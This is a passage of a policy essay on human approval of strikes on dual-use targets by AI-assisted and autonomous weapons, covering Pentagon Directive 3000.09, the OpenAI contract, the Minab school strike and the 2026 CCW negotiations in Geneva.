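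- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by striking objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense for incoming missiles, but the first exemption would be odd in a rule about targets. The directive requires no senior review for a missile that an operator aims at a city's power station, but it does require one for a drone that searches a desert for military radars. The drafters were trying to control weapons that might attack something their users did not intend, rather than rank targets by the harm that a correctly aimed strike would do.

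In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary may waive the senior review at the request of any reviewing official. The waiver does not cover the requirement for human judgement or the duty to obey the law of war. An officer who receives a weapon under a waiver therefore still has the same legal duties, but has less assurance that senior officials have examined how the weapon behaves.

The directive also accepts some errors. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean eliminating the risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for a weapon that protects a ship, but the directive does not specify an acceptable error rate or distinguish between a radar and a power station.

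There is limited evidence on how closely Pentagon projects follow such policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Three officials did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools, so the survey does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But it suggests that officers should not assume someone will notice when a fielded system begins to behave differently.

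### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It also requires a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security.

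The memorandum calls for AI systems to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not direct the Pentagon to keep, strengthen or remove the phrase about appropriate human judgement. A system could respect the chain of command by waiting for a general's consent to each strike, or by acting within a broad permission the general gave a week earlier.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The letter shows what he feared, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon planned any of those changes.

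Congress could put a requirement into law, and a secretary of defense could not remove it by issuing a new directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans retain authority over the use of lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

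If such a law defined "lethal force" by a weapon's immediate effects, it might not cover some of the most harmful strikes on dual-use objects. A strike on an unstaffed substation, for example, might kill nobody directly but still cut off power to a hospital.

### The OpenAI contract

A company's limits on the military use of its software can also depend on these approval rules. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models to the Pentagon, which had just fallen out with another AI company, Anthropic, over Anthropic's ban on using its model for fully autonomous weapons.

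OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the relevant part of the contract. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". OpenAI also describes its own position in stricter terms, ruling out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems.

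The contract language is therefore weaker than the company's stated position. If the Department had a policy that a general must approve every strike on a power station, the contract would bar an OpenAI model from directing an autonomous strike on one without that approval. If the Department has no such policy and no law requires human control, this clause does not stop the model from directing the strike.

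The clause's reference to "human control" is also a problem, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control". A government lawyer could therefore argue that no Department policy requires human control of autonomous weapons. OpenAI could reply that the parties plainly meant any rule that reserves a decision for a human, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect. That reading is more sensible, but even under it the clause applies only if a rule reserves the decision for a human.

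OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to current law and policy. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They argue that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use unless a contract has a clause freezing the law, and the published text has none. They cite legal experts who reached similar conclusions, including Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who pointed out that the Department can change its own policies whenever it wants.

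Some of their precedents fit better than others. In one, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a railway's promise of free lifetime travel to a couple after Congress banned free passes. That case shows that a contract cannot override a later prohibition, but it doesn't follow that a contract loses its limits when the government becomes more permissive, because a supplier and a customer can agree on stricter terms than the law requires. Their case about savings banks is closer. The banks had promised to comply with "all applicable" laws, which the Court read to include future laws.

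The contract's wording supports their conclusion more directly than the precedents do. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing AI before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. OpenAI may have a reasonable argument that the Department accepted the 2023 testing standards, but it has a much weaker argument that the contract preserved every 2023 rule on human approval. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, and other parts could change this assessment.

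Howard and Versweyveld slightly understate the clause's effect when they treat it as adding no significant constraint. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department violated its terms, so the Department could lose access to the software if it broke its own approval rule. But the June memorandum makes that remedy harder to use. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. It also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit government use.

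OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Keeping the model in the cloud is a strong safeguard for a drone that has lost its data link, but a weaker one for a connected drone, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and other software could send that choice to the drone. CSIS makes a related argument that the software chain that finds and attacks targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

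A contract that follows current law can also become stricter when the law does. If Congress passed a provision like Kelly's that required human authority over lethal strikes, the contract would bar the software from directing those strikes on its own. How well the contract protects a power station therefore depends mostly on what Congress and the Pentagon decide about approval.

### Delay and error

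Approval takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on the target. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone systems to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that any rejection must come with a signed explanation, and that requesters must alert the secretary's office if they get no answer within 30 days. The memorandum concerns fielding and does not change the rules on operational use.

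Requiring a signed explanation only for refusals makes sense for defences against drones, because a base without them may be attacked tomorrow. It would be a poor model for approving strikes on power stations, because it gives a busy officer a reason to say yes. For a dual-use target, the officer should have to explain an approval.

A simple calculation shows when another check is worth the delay. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed strike is a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes that the check would catch, and *H* the harm from a mistaken strike. Let *q* be the chance that the delay loses the target and *V* the value of hitting it. On average, the check prevents more harm than the delay costs if:

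*p* × *c* × *H* > *q* × *V*

Suppose a mobile radar in an empty valley has a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong target, a check would catch half of such mistakes, and the radar has a 60 per cent chance of escaping during the delay. The check is worthwhile only if the harm of a mistake is more than 120 times the value of the strike. For a gas plant, suppose the chance of a mistake is 30 per cent because its military use is uncertain, the check again catches half, and there is a 1 per cent chance of losing the opportunity during the delay. The check is worthwhile if the harm of a mistake is more than about one-fifteenth of the value of the strike.

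These figures are invented, and nobody can put harm and military value on an exact common scale. The calculation only helps in choosing between procedures that could each satisfy the law. It cannot justify a strike that the law prohibits, however valuable. The results differ greatly mainly because radars, unlike power stations, move.

Fixed targets can still become urgent. An attacker might want to cut an air base's power an hour before an offensive, and would lose much of the advantage if approval came the next morning. But staff usually know about such a plan well in advance, so they can do the engineering and legal work early and leave the approver to check the facts that may have changed.

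The number of targets also affects how much of officers' time approval takes. American forces reportedly used AI to help detect and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Fakti.bg. Fifteen minutes of an officer's time for each target would take 250 hours, or about 21 officers working 12-hour shifts. If 50 of the targets were dual-use and received two hours each, while the other 950 received five minutes each, the total would fall to about 179 hours, even though each dual-use target would get eight times as much attention. An approval means little if the officer merely accepts what the software recommends, so the officer must be able to use this time to examine the evidence and refuse the strike.

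### Three rules applied to five objects

An approval rule could adopt the ICRC's limit and allow advance approval only for military objectives by nature. This would be easy to apply and would prevent autonomous attacks on trucks, gas plants and television stations. But it does not specify who should approve the individual strikes that remain possible, so a lieutenant could still authorise a missile against a gas plant unless another order prevented it.

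A more permissive rule would allow advance approval for any military objective if the person activating the weapon was satisfied that every strike would be lawful. This would preserve the most freedom for a force that expects jamming or has little time. But it would also let commanders approve strikes on dual-use objects in advance, when they can rarely know enough to do so lawfully. Careful commanders would therefore rarely use this permission, and great harm could follow if careless ones did.

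Graded approval combines the ICRC's limit for autonomous strikes with higher approval levels for more difficult objects. It needs more staff and clearer communications than the other rules, and it will sometimes let a lawful target escape, especially a truck whose status nobody can confirm in time. But it delays strikes mainly where the attacker can wait. It also sends decisions to people who can find out how a strike on a power station would affect the city that depends on it.

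The table's ranks for graded approval are suggestions, since the treaty sets none. All three rules are subject to the ordinary law, so an object that is not a military objective may not be attacked at any level of approval.

| Object | Objectives by nature only | Any military objective | Graded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | Advance approval possible | Advance approval possible | A local commander may approve in advance, within limits of area, time and civilian risk. Near homes or a nuclear station, a higher commander must give strike approval. |
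| Requisitioned truck | Strike approval, with no set level | Advance approval possible if the commander is satisfied that every matching truck will be in military use | A local commander gives strike approval, based on a current observation of that truck. |
| Gas plant | Strike approval, with no set level | Advance approval possible in principle, but the commander can rarely predict the military gain and civilian harm | A senior commander gives strike approval after advice from engineers, intelligence staff and lawyers. |
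| Television station | Strike approval, with no set level | Advance approval possible in principle, but sensors cannot establish military use | A senior commander gives strike approval, with current evidence of military use and a written reason. |
| Nuclear plant | Strike approval, with no set level; Article 56 applies where binding | No added limit on advance approval; Article 56 applies where binding | No strike by default. Only the highest command may consider an exception, after a written assessment of the risk of a release. |

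## Keeping the approval informed and up to date

An officer of the right rank can approve a strike on one named building and still destroy a school if the target file describes the building's former use. The evidence so far suggests that something like this happened at Minab in southern Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

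The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to coordinates people have chosen, so no machine selected the school after launch. Requiring a human to approve each strike would not by itself have prevented the error. The same kind of error could easily happen with a power station or a broadcaster, because their legal status also depends on their current use.

### The outdated record behind the Minab strike

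The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. By then the building had been a school for about ten years. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission noted that a wall separated the school from the base and that public sources showed the school's murals, signs and playground.

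An American intelligence analyst reportedly flagged changes to the site in 2019. But the analyst's entry went into a system not connected to the authoritative targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Other safeguards also failed. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. Staff also did much of the target preparation in minutes, whereas it had taken hours in earlier wars.

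They used the Maven Smart System for this, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and other data into one picture of the battlefield and suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Anthropic's chatbot Claude is part of Maven, according to Defense One (2026).

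Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, sources had blamed humans rather than AI, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

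These accounts are compatible if staff trusted the software to do a check that it did not do. CNN's account is harder to reconcile with them, because officers who ignore a system's warnings are relying on it too little. All the accounts could be true if different staff were involved, or if the warnings came from a different part of the system. Outdated data is the better-supported cause, since it appears in both the preliminary official finding and later reporting. Over-reliance on AI has been reported as a contributing cause, but the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed it. None of these accounts describes software mistaking the school for a base by itself.

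The legal assessment depends on what the people responsible knew. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Recklessness is much easier to prove if the warnings that CNN's sources described reached the people who approved the strike than if the only warning was in a database they could not see. The mission is not a court, and the US State Department rejected its report.

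The mission also found that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). This does not fit easily with a simple mistake about an old building, though the Pentagon's full findings might explain the discrepancy.

### What the approver needs to see

The person approving a strike on a dual-use object needs to know what the object does now, who depends on it and what else the attacker could strike. For each fact, the file should also give the source and when somebody last observed it. The date of the last edit is no substitute, since an analyst can correct a spelling mistake today in a ten-year-old description.

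This is part of a possible approval file for the gas-fired power station that supplies both an air base and a city. The entries and time limits are invented, and the commander is reading the file at 18:00.

| Question | Entry | Source and time of observation | Check again by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the air base use the station now? | Yes, it draws 40 MW | Grid data, 17:30 today | 18:30 today |
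| When would a power cut affect the base? | After ten days, when its generator fuel runs out | Fuel delivery records, 20:00 yesterday | 20:00 today |
| Who else depends on the station? | Hospitals with three days of fuel and a waterworks with one | Survey by local engineers, four days ago | In three days |
| What else could the attacker strike? | The transformer at the base | Satellite image, 09:00 today | 21:00 today |
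| How reliable is the software that proposed the station? | It misjudged the current use of 8 per cent of power stations in tests | Test of 400 stations, last month | After any change to the software or its data |

An overall accuracy figure would be a poor substitute for the last entry. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts (Air Force Times). Palantir may have improved the software since then. But even perfect object recognition might not have saved the school at Minab, because software can correctly recognise a building without establishing who uses it.

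The file should also contain evidence against the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested that software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a human. Such a check could well have flagged a school that had been open for years. It would be much less useful for a warehouse that secretly supplies drone parts. An enemy could also put a false school on a public map, but the attacker would only have to check the target again, since a false entry does not make a military building civilian.

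An approver who spends twenty minutes on a file can still miss a note held in another system. The attacker must use information from all sources reasonably available, in the ICRC's words, and a military controls whether its own databases are connected. If linking the two systems was practicable, it is hard for the military to argue that the 2019 note was unavailable because nobody had linked them, though the individual officer has a stronger excuse.

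### Turning the duty to cancel into limits on the weapon

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be called off if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC says the attacker must keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves.

An approval can support this duty by expiring. Its time limit should be set by the essential fact that goes out of date first. In the example, that is the air base's use of the station, which goes out of date at 18:30. A missile launched at 18:00 with a two-hour flight would arrive ninety minutes too late. The commander could launch from closer, have somebody reconfirm the grid data during the flight, or justify a longer limit because the base's use is known to be steady. Extending the limit by two hours just because the missile is slow would defeat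 its purpose.

The approval should cover only the named object. If a drone cannot find the power station at the expected coordinates, it should not search for a similar building nearby. The approval should also cover only a stated number of weapons, because an order to "destroy the station" could lead to repeated strikes after the first has stopped the power supply to the base. The ICRC also wants to limit the number of strikes in a single operation of an autonomous weapon.

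Two missiles hit the school in Minab. Outlook India reports that the children had gathered around their teachers after the first, and that the second killed even more people. When an attacker sends two weapons in quick succession, nobody has time to learn from the first explosion that the target was wrong. A delay would give time to check the target again, but defenders may use it to prepare and rescuers may enter the building. The second strike should therefore need a new approval that counts the rescuers among the civilians at risk.

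A stop command is useful only while there is time to act on it. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second, an analyst needs 20 seconds to recognise a problem, and an officer needs another 10 to send the order. The drone travels 1,500 metres in those 30 seconds. If a bus full of workers arrives at the power station when the drone is a kilometre away, the order will come too late. A slower approach or a wide turn before the final dive would give the operators more time, but it might expose the drone to air defences.

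Stopping an attack should be easier than starting one, so anyone in the control room who sees a serious problem should be able to suspend it, but only the approver should be able to resume it. Staff also need to choose in advance where a cancelled weapon will go, because a loaded drone diverted from a power station could still crash into flats.

An enemy may send false commands over the radio link. A false approval could start an unlawful strike, which is worse than losing one strike to a false stop order. The system should therefore require much stronger proof for an approval than for a stop order, but it should still check that a stop order comes from its own side.

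### Lost links and jamming

Many officers would object that strike approval depends on communications that an enemy will try to jam. If a weapon must call off its attack whenever its link fails, an enemy could use jammers to protect every power station, including those that are lawful targets.

This objection is weaker for fixed objects. A general can approve a missile strike on one power station before launch, using a secure line far from the front, and jamming around the station does not undo that approval. Jamming does stop the attacker from cancelling the strike, but this matters less if staff confirmed the facts shortly before launch and the flight is short. The longer the flight, the more the attacker needs a working link or a different weapon.

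What the weapon should do after losing its link depends on the target:

- If nobody has yet approved a strike on a dual-use object, the weapon should not strike.
- If a commander has approved the strike, the weapon could continue only if the approval is still valid and the link failed within a stated final period, such as two minutes before impact.
- If the link failed earlier, the weapon should fly to a holding area and try to reconnect, then abandon the attack if it cannot.
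- If a commander has approved attacks on military radars in advance, the weapon can continue within its limits of area and time, unless the approval required supervision.

The final period allows an attacker to strike a power station surrounded by short-range jammers. Nobody can cancel the attack during that time, so two minutes may be too long for a television station with people going in and out. No treaty sets the length of this period, which needs to reflect how quickly the danger to civilians can change at the kind of object being attacked.

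The ICRC would go further for autonomous weapons by requiring effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Under its interpretation of the duty to take precautions, an attacker may also have to choose a slower drone with a jam-resistant link if one is available and practical.

Jamming is a more serious problem with mobile objects such as a truck carrying soldiers, which may be gone by the time the link recovers. Full autonomy might not hit many of these targets either. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The Ukrainian companies that spoke to the outlet know about jamming, and they gave the risk of harming civilians as a reason for keeping a human involved in the final strike. Their field experience is relevant, but it was reported in interviews and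 may not apply to better software.

### Whether human approval catches errors

Human approval can catch a mistake only if the approver has information that reveals it. A person who sees a false target on live video may well stop the attack. But a careful officer who reads every line of a target record may still approve a mistaken strike if the record is ten years out of date.

Suppose staff propose 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Thirty of those errors come from old records, and the other 20 are mistakes that a careful reader could find in the file. An officer who catches 80 per cent of the visible mistakes removes 16 wrong targets, leaving 34. A second officer who reads the same files just as carefully would remove about three more. If the second officer instead checks recent images and catches 80 per cent of the errors from old records, only 10 wrong targets remain. These numbers are invented,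 but they show why checking an independent source can catch more errors than a second review of the same files.

Automation bias makes the approver's task harder. It is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion or to stop looking for problems because the computer has not reported any. The officials said Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old intelligence, which closely fits the second form. But the officials were speaking anonymously about a confidential investigation and did not measure how often staff would have caught such errors without Maven.

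One disastrous failure in the war in Iran shows that human approval could fail, but the war provides little evidence of how often it worked. The published accounts do not give the number of proposed targets that officers refused or errors they caught.

After Minab, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. If true, this is a little evidence that software can help people find mistakes they missed. But it comes from a single anonymous source, and it is unclear how many of the anomalies were real errors or how many errors the tools overlooked. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, warns that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

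Lawfare argues that the fault at Minab lay in the Pentagon's decision-making process, not in whether it used AI. This usefully corrects accounts that blame a chatbot, but the software's design is also part of that process. An operator may decide differently when a large green "approve" button appears beside a confident recommendation than when the screen first prompts them to consider what evidence would show that the building is civilian.

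One possible safeguard is to require the officer to record a provisional view before seeing the software's recommendation, and to explain the final choice if the two differ. This prevents the recommendation from shaping the officer's first impression, but it takes longer and will not help if the officer and the software rely on the same old record. Somebody other than the person proposing the target should also have to resolve any warning about old intelligence before the strike can proceed.

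### Signs that approval has become a formality

An auditor cannot judge an approval system from the number of signatures. The table lists more useful measures and possible innocent explanations for suspicious results.

| Warning sign | What an auditor could measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals take only seconds | Median time spent on each file, by type of object | The approver studied the target earlier |
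| Officers almost never refuse | Refusals and requests for more information per 100 proposals | Staff removed weak proposals beforehand |
| Strikes rely on old facts | Age, at impact, of the oldest essential fact | That fact changes slowly, such as the time needed to replace a turbine |
| Officers dismiss warnings | Share of warnings dismissed, and how many later proved correct | The software produces too many false warnings |
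| Written reasons look alike | Share copied from the software or from earlier approvals | The targets really are similar |
| Nobody cancels an approved strike | Cancellations compared with the number of times relevant facts changed | Few of the changes affected the legal judgement |

A refusal rate near zero is more worrying when the auditor knows that some proposals are likely to be faulty. Suppose earlier checks found that 2 per cent were wrong, and officers have since approved 500 in a row. At that rate, ten of the 500 would be wrong on average. If errors are independent, the chance that there are none is 0.98^500, or about one in 24,000. Unless staff have greatly improved the proposals since the checks, the officers have almost certainly missed some errors.

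Auditors can measure the officers' performance more directly by adding files with known faults during exercises. One file might still list a military user that left a power station last week, and another might omit a hospital that depends on the station. If officers catch 30 of 40 faulty files, their catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 per cent. The test also needs files without faults, because an officer who refuses everything would catch every fault. Auditors should also vary the workload, since a rate measured with five targets a day may be a poor guide to performance on the first night of a war.

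To examine real strikes, auditors need a copy of exactly what the approver saw, including the warnings and the age of each fact. A database that shows only its latest contents is not enough, because somebody may have corrected the record after the strike. A log should also show when each person opened the file, what they changed and why they approved it. These records should be kept even though they could reveal military secrets, so the auditors will need security clearance.

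The auditors should also work outside the command that carried out the strike. In the Minab case, the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that the general submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command had held it since. Appointing an outside investigator therefore did not ensure that the decision to publish would be independent too.

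A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, but by early July the Trump administration had still not formally released any findings. In October, according to The Straits Times, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete, so a rule for future strikes should count from the day the military learns of possible civilian deaths.

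## Writing target limits into international rules

A military can set approval levels in its own orders, but those orders do not bind its allies or enemies. States have spent more than ten years discussing common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block a clause that most others want.

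### The target clause from 2023 to July 2026

A group of governmental experts prepares the parties' decisions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it adopted a report calling on states to limit the types of targets these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Under that wording, each state decides which types of targets to allow.

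From 2024 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. The text under discussion in February 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Article 36 (2025) explained this restriction as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, which make it hard to respect the rule of distinction.

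The ICRC cites paragraph 6D(iv) of the May 2025 draft and paragraph 7E of the December 2025 draft as earlier forms of the by-nature limit, but paragraph 7E does not contain the words "by nature". The December draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems). Under it, states should keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". Under paragraph 7B, states should also limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself.

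The draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026 no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed restoring the limit as paragraph 36(b) bis, which would provide "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". It thought removing the limit had significantly weakened the draft, but still considered the text a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations.

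### What "military objects" would exclude

Additional Protocol I does not define "military objects". If the term means the same as "military objectives", a gas plant that supplies an air base, a requisitioned truck and a television mast that relays army signals would each qualify whenever it met the two conditions in Article 52(2). If it means objects of a military character, all three would be excluded and the clause would come close to the by-nature limit. A state could also read the term as covering anything the army operates, which would include the truck but not the gas plant.

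The structure of the December draft favours a narrow reading. Another paragraph already prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilian objects, so a clause that permitted attacks on every military objective would add little apart from the perimeter. But an earlier draft used the words "by nature", and a state that wanted more freedom could argue that the change was deliberate. The ICRC's reading makes better sense of the clause, but the wording is too loose to hold a reluctant state to that reading.

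The word "objects" excludes attacks aimed at people, including soldiers. The ICRC's clause is less clear because lawyers also use its term "military objectives" for enemy combatants. That ambiguity makes it important that the ICRC proposed a separate ban on weapons triggered by people or designed to target them.

Even the narrowest reading would have left gaps, because paragraph 7 lists measures that states "should" ensure and presents them as examples of human judgement and control. A state that let an autonomous weapon search for substations could say it had relied on other measures, such as a short time limit.

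### Objections to new limits

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It said that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

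Accuracy is a poor argument against limiting autonomous attacks on power stations, because even a perfectly aimed strike can cut off a city's water. A more accurate weapon may well reduce harm when it attacks a radar. If each state chose its own form of human control, one army could require approval for each strike on a power station while its enemy approved such attacks a week in advance.

Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient. Its delegation wanted the text to require a lawful result without prescribing how people reach the decision, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the experts' final session. It objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use, because people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits and plan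 a mission. It asked for the control measures to apply only "where appropriate".

Those earlier decisions can work for a weapon that recognises only missile-defence radars, but they are much less useful for an attack on a gas plant, because the weapon's designer cannot know which hospitals will depend on the plant during a future war. Israel's objection would apply directly to a clause requiring human approval for strikes on dual-use objects, since such a clause prescribes a decision as well as a result.

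Australia also told the session that it could not support measures that applied in all circumstances. According to Reaching Critical Will, in 2025 it had joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and seven other states in submitting draft articles with prohibitions and other measures based on existing law. A state can therefore oppose additional limits and still support written rules.

The ICRC wants the instrument to go beyond current law, and says its proposed limits would add to existing duties. Varella reports that Pakistan made a similar argument in March 2026, when it asked states to judge a safeguard by whether it addresses new problems rather than whether its wording is already in the law. Pakistan's test is the better one for a new instrument, but it does not oblige any state to accept a particular safeguard.

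### Judgement, care and control

In September, Pakistan objected to the American phrase from the March session, "good faith human judgement and care". It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the rule required only care, a diligent commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan preferred wording that also required people to be able to put their judgement into effect.

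Norway relied on the duty of constant care in Article 57, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. A decision made before activation will therefore not always be enough.

Earlier in the debate, Singapore had objected to Irish wording under which people would keep the ability to apply their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that a human may be unable to intervene meaningfully when missiles arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Both are reasonable objections to a duty of continuous control. Norway said it wanted people to be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one, and was not asking for continuous control. A rule could accommodate all three states by allowing people to approve defence against missiles in advance, while requiring a person to decide at the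 time whether to attack a power station.

By September the American position was more detailed than its March phrase. The US delegation said the law on attacks always requires a responsible chain of command, some assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. How thorough the assessment must be would depend on what is feasible, for example in the time available. Measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack would apply only "to the extent feasible".

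The United States wanted stricter wording than the chair on one point. The chair's draft called for people to be able to limit a weapon's effects, and the American delegation replied that people must actually limit those effects as the law requires. But the delegation treated the types of targets as one of several things a commander might adjust, and did not propose a fixed list.

### The debate on target types

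During the same debate, the ICRC asked to add the by-nature limit to the chair's paragraph on restricting a weapon's effects. Most of the delegations that spoke next discussed "control" and "human judgement" instead. China, however, wanted to keep the reference to types of targets and remove the limits on scale, duration and area, arguing that forces can meet the legal requirements in different ways on different battlefields.

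States that otherwise disagreed therefore supported a general reference to target types, partly because it settles so little. Under China's version, a state could choose "military radars" or "energy facilities" as the permitted type and let the weapon search an entire region.

States also disagreed about the chair's decision to drop the number of engagements from the same paragraph. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number, but thought that limiting how many engagements could take place before a human had to authorise more would give armed forces practical guidance.

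Such a limit matters most when a weapon is making mistakes. Suppose a commander launches 40 munitions against a type of radar, and one strike in ten hits the wrong object. Without a limit, there will be four mistaken strikes on average. If the weapons must stop after five engagements, there will be an average of half a mistaken strike before somebody reviews the results. The reviewer must be able to detect the mistake, which may be difficult if jamming has cut the video link.

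### The report adopted in September 2026

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained his main changes without mentioning that he had restored the by-nature limit, which suggests that the revised draft did not include it. He removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring the weapons. Some delegations had objected to treaty language such as "shall", but he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Switzerland called the revised text the minimum needed to move forward.

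The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Delegates had stopped the clock that evening, and the meeting ended early on the morning of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

In den Bosch later summarised the result for the United Nations preparatory meeting. The report contains a description of autonomous weapons, prohibitions and other rules based on the law of war, and a requirement for control and human judgement. It also covers risks over a weapon's working life and responsibility for its use. The group recommended that the November review conference endorse these elements without prejudging whether they would become a treaty.

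His summary does not mention types of targets, so it does not show whether the report contains a general limit or any limit by nature. The authoritative wording is in the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists separately from the July and September drafts. Neither draft reliably shows what the final report says about targets, because delegations kept changing the text until the end.

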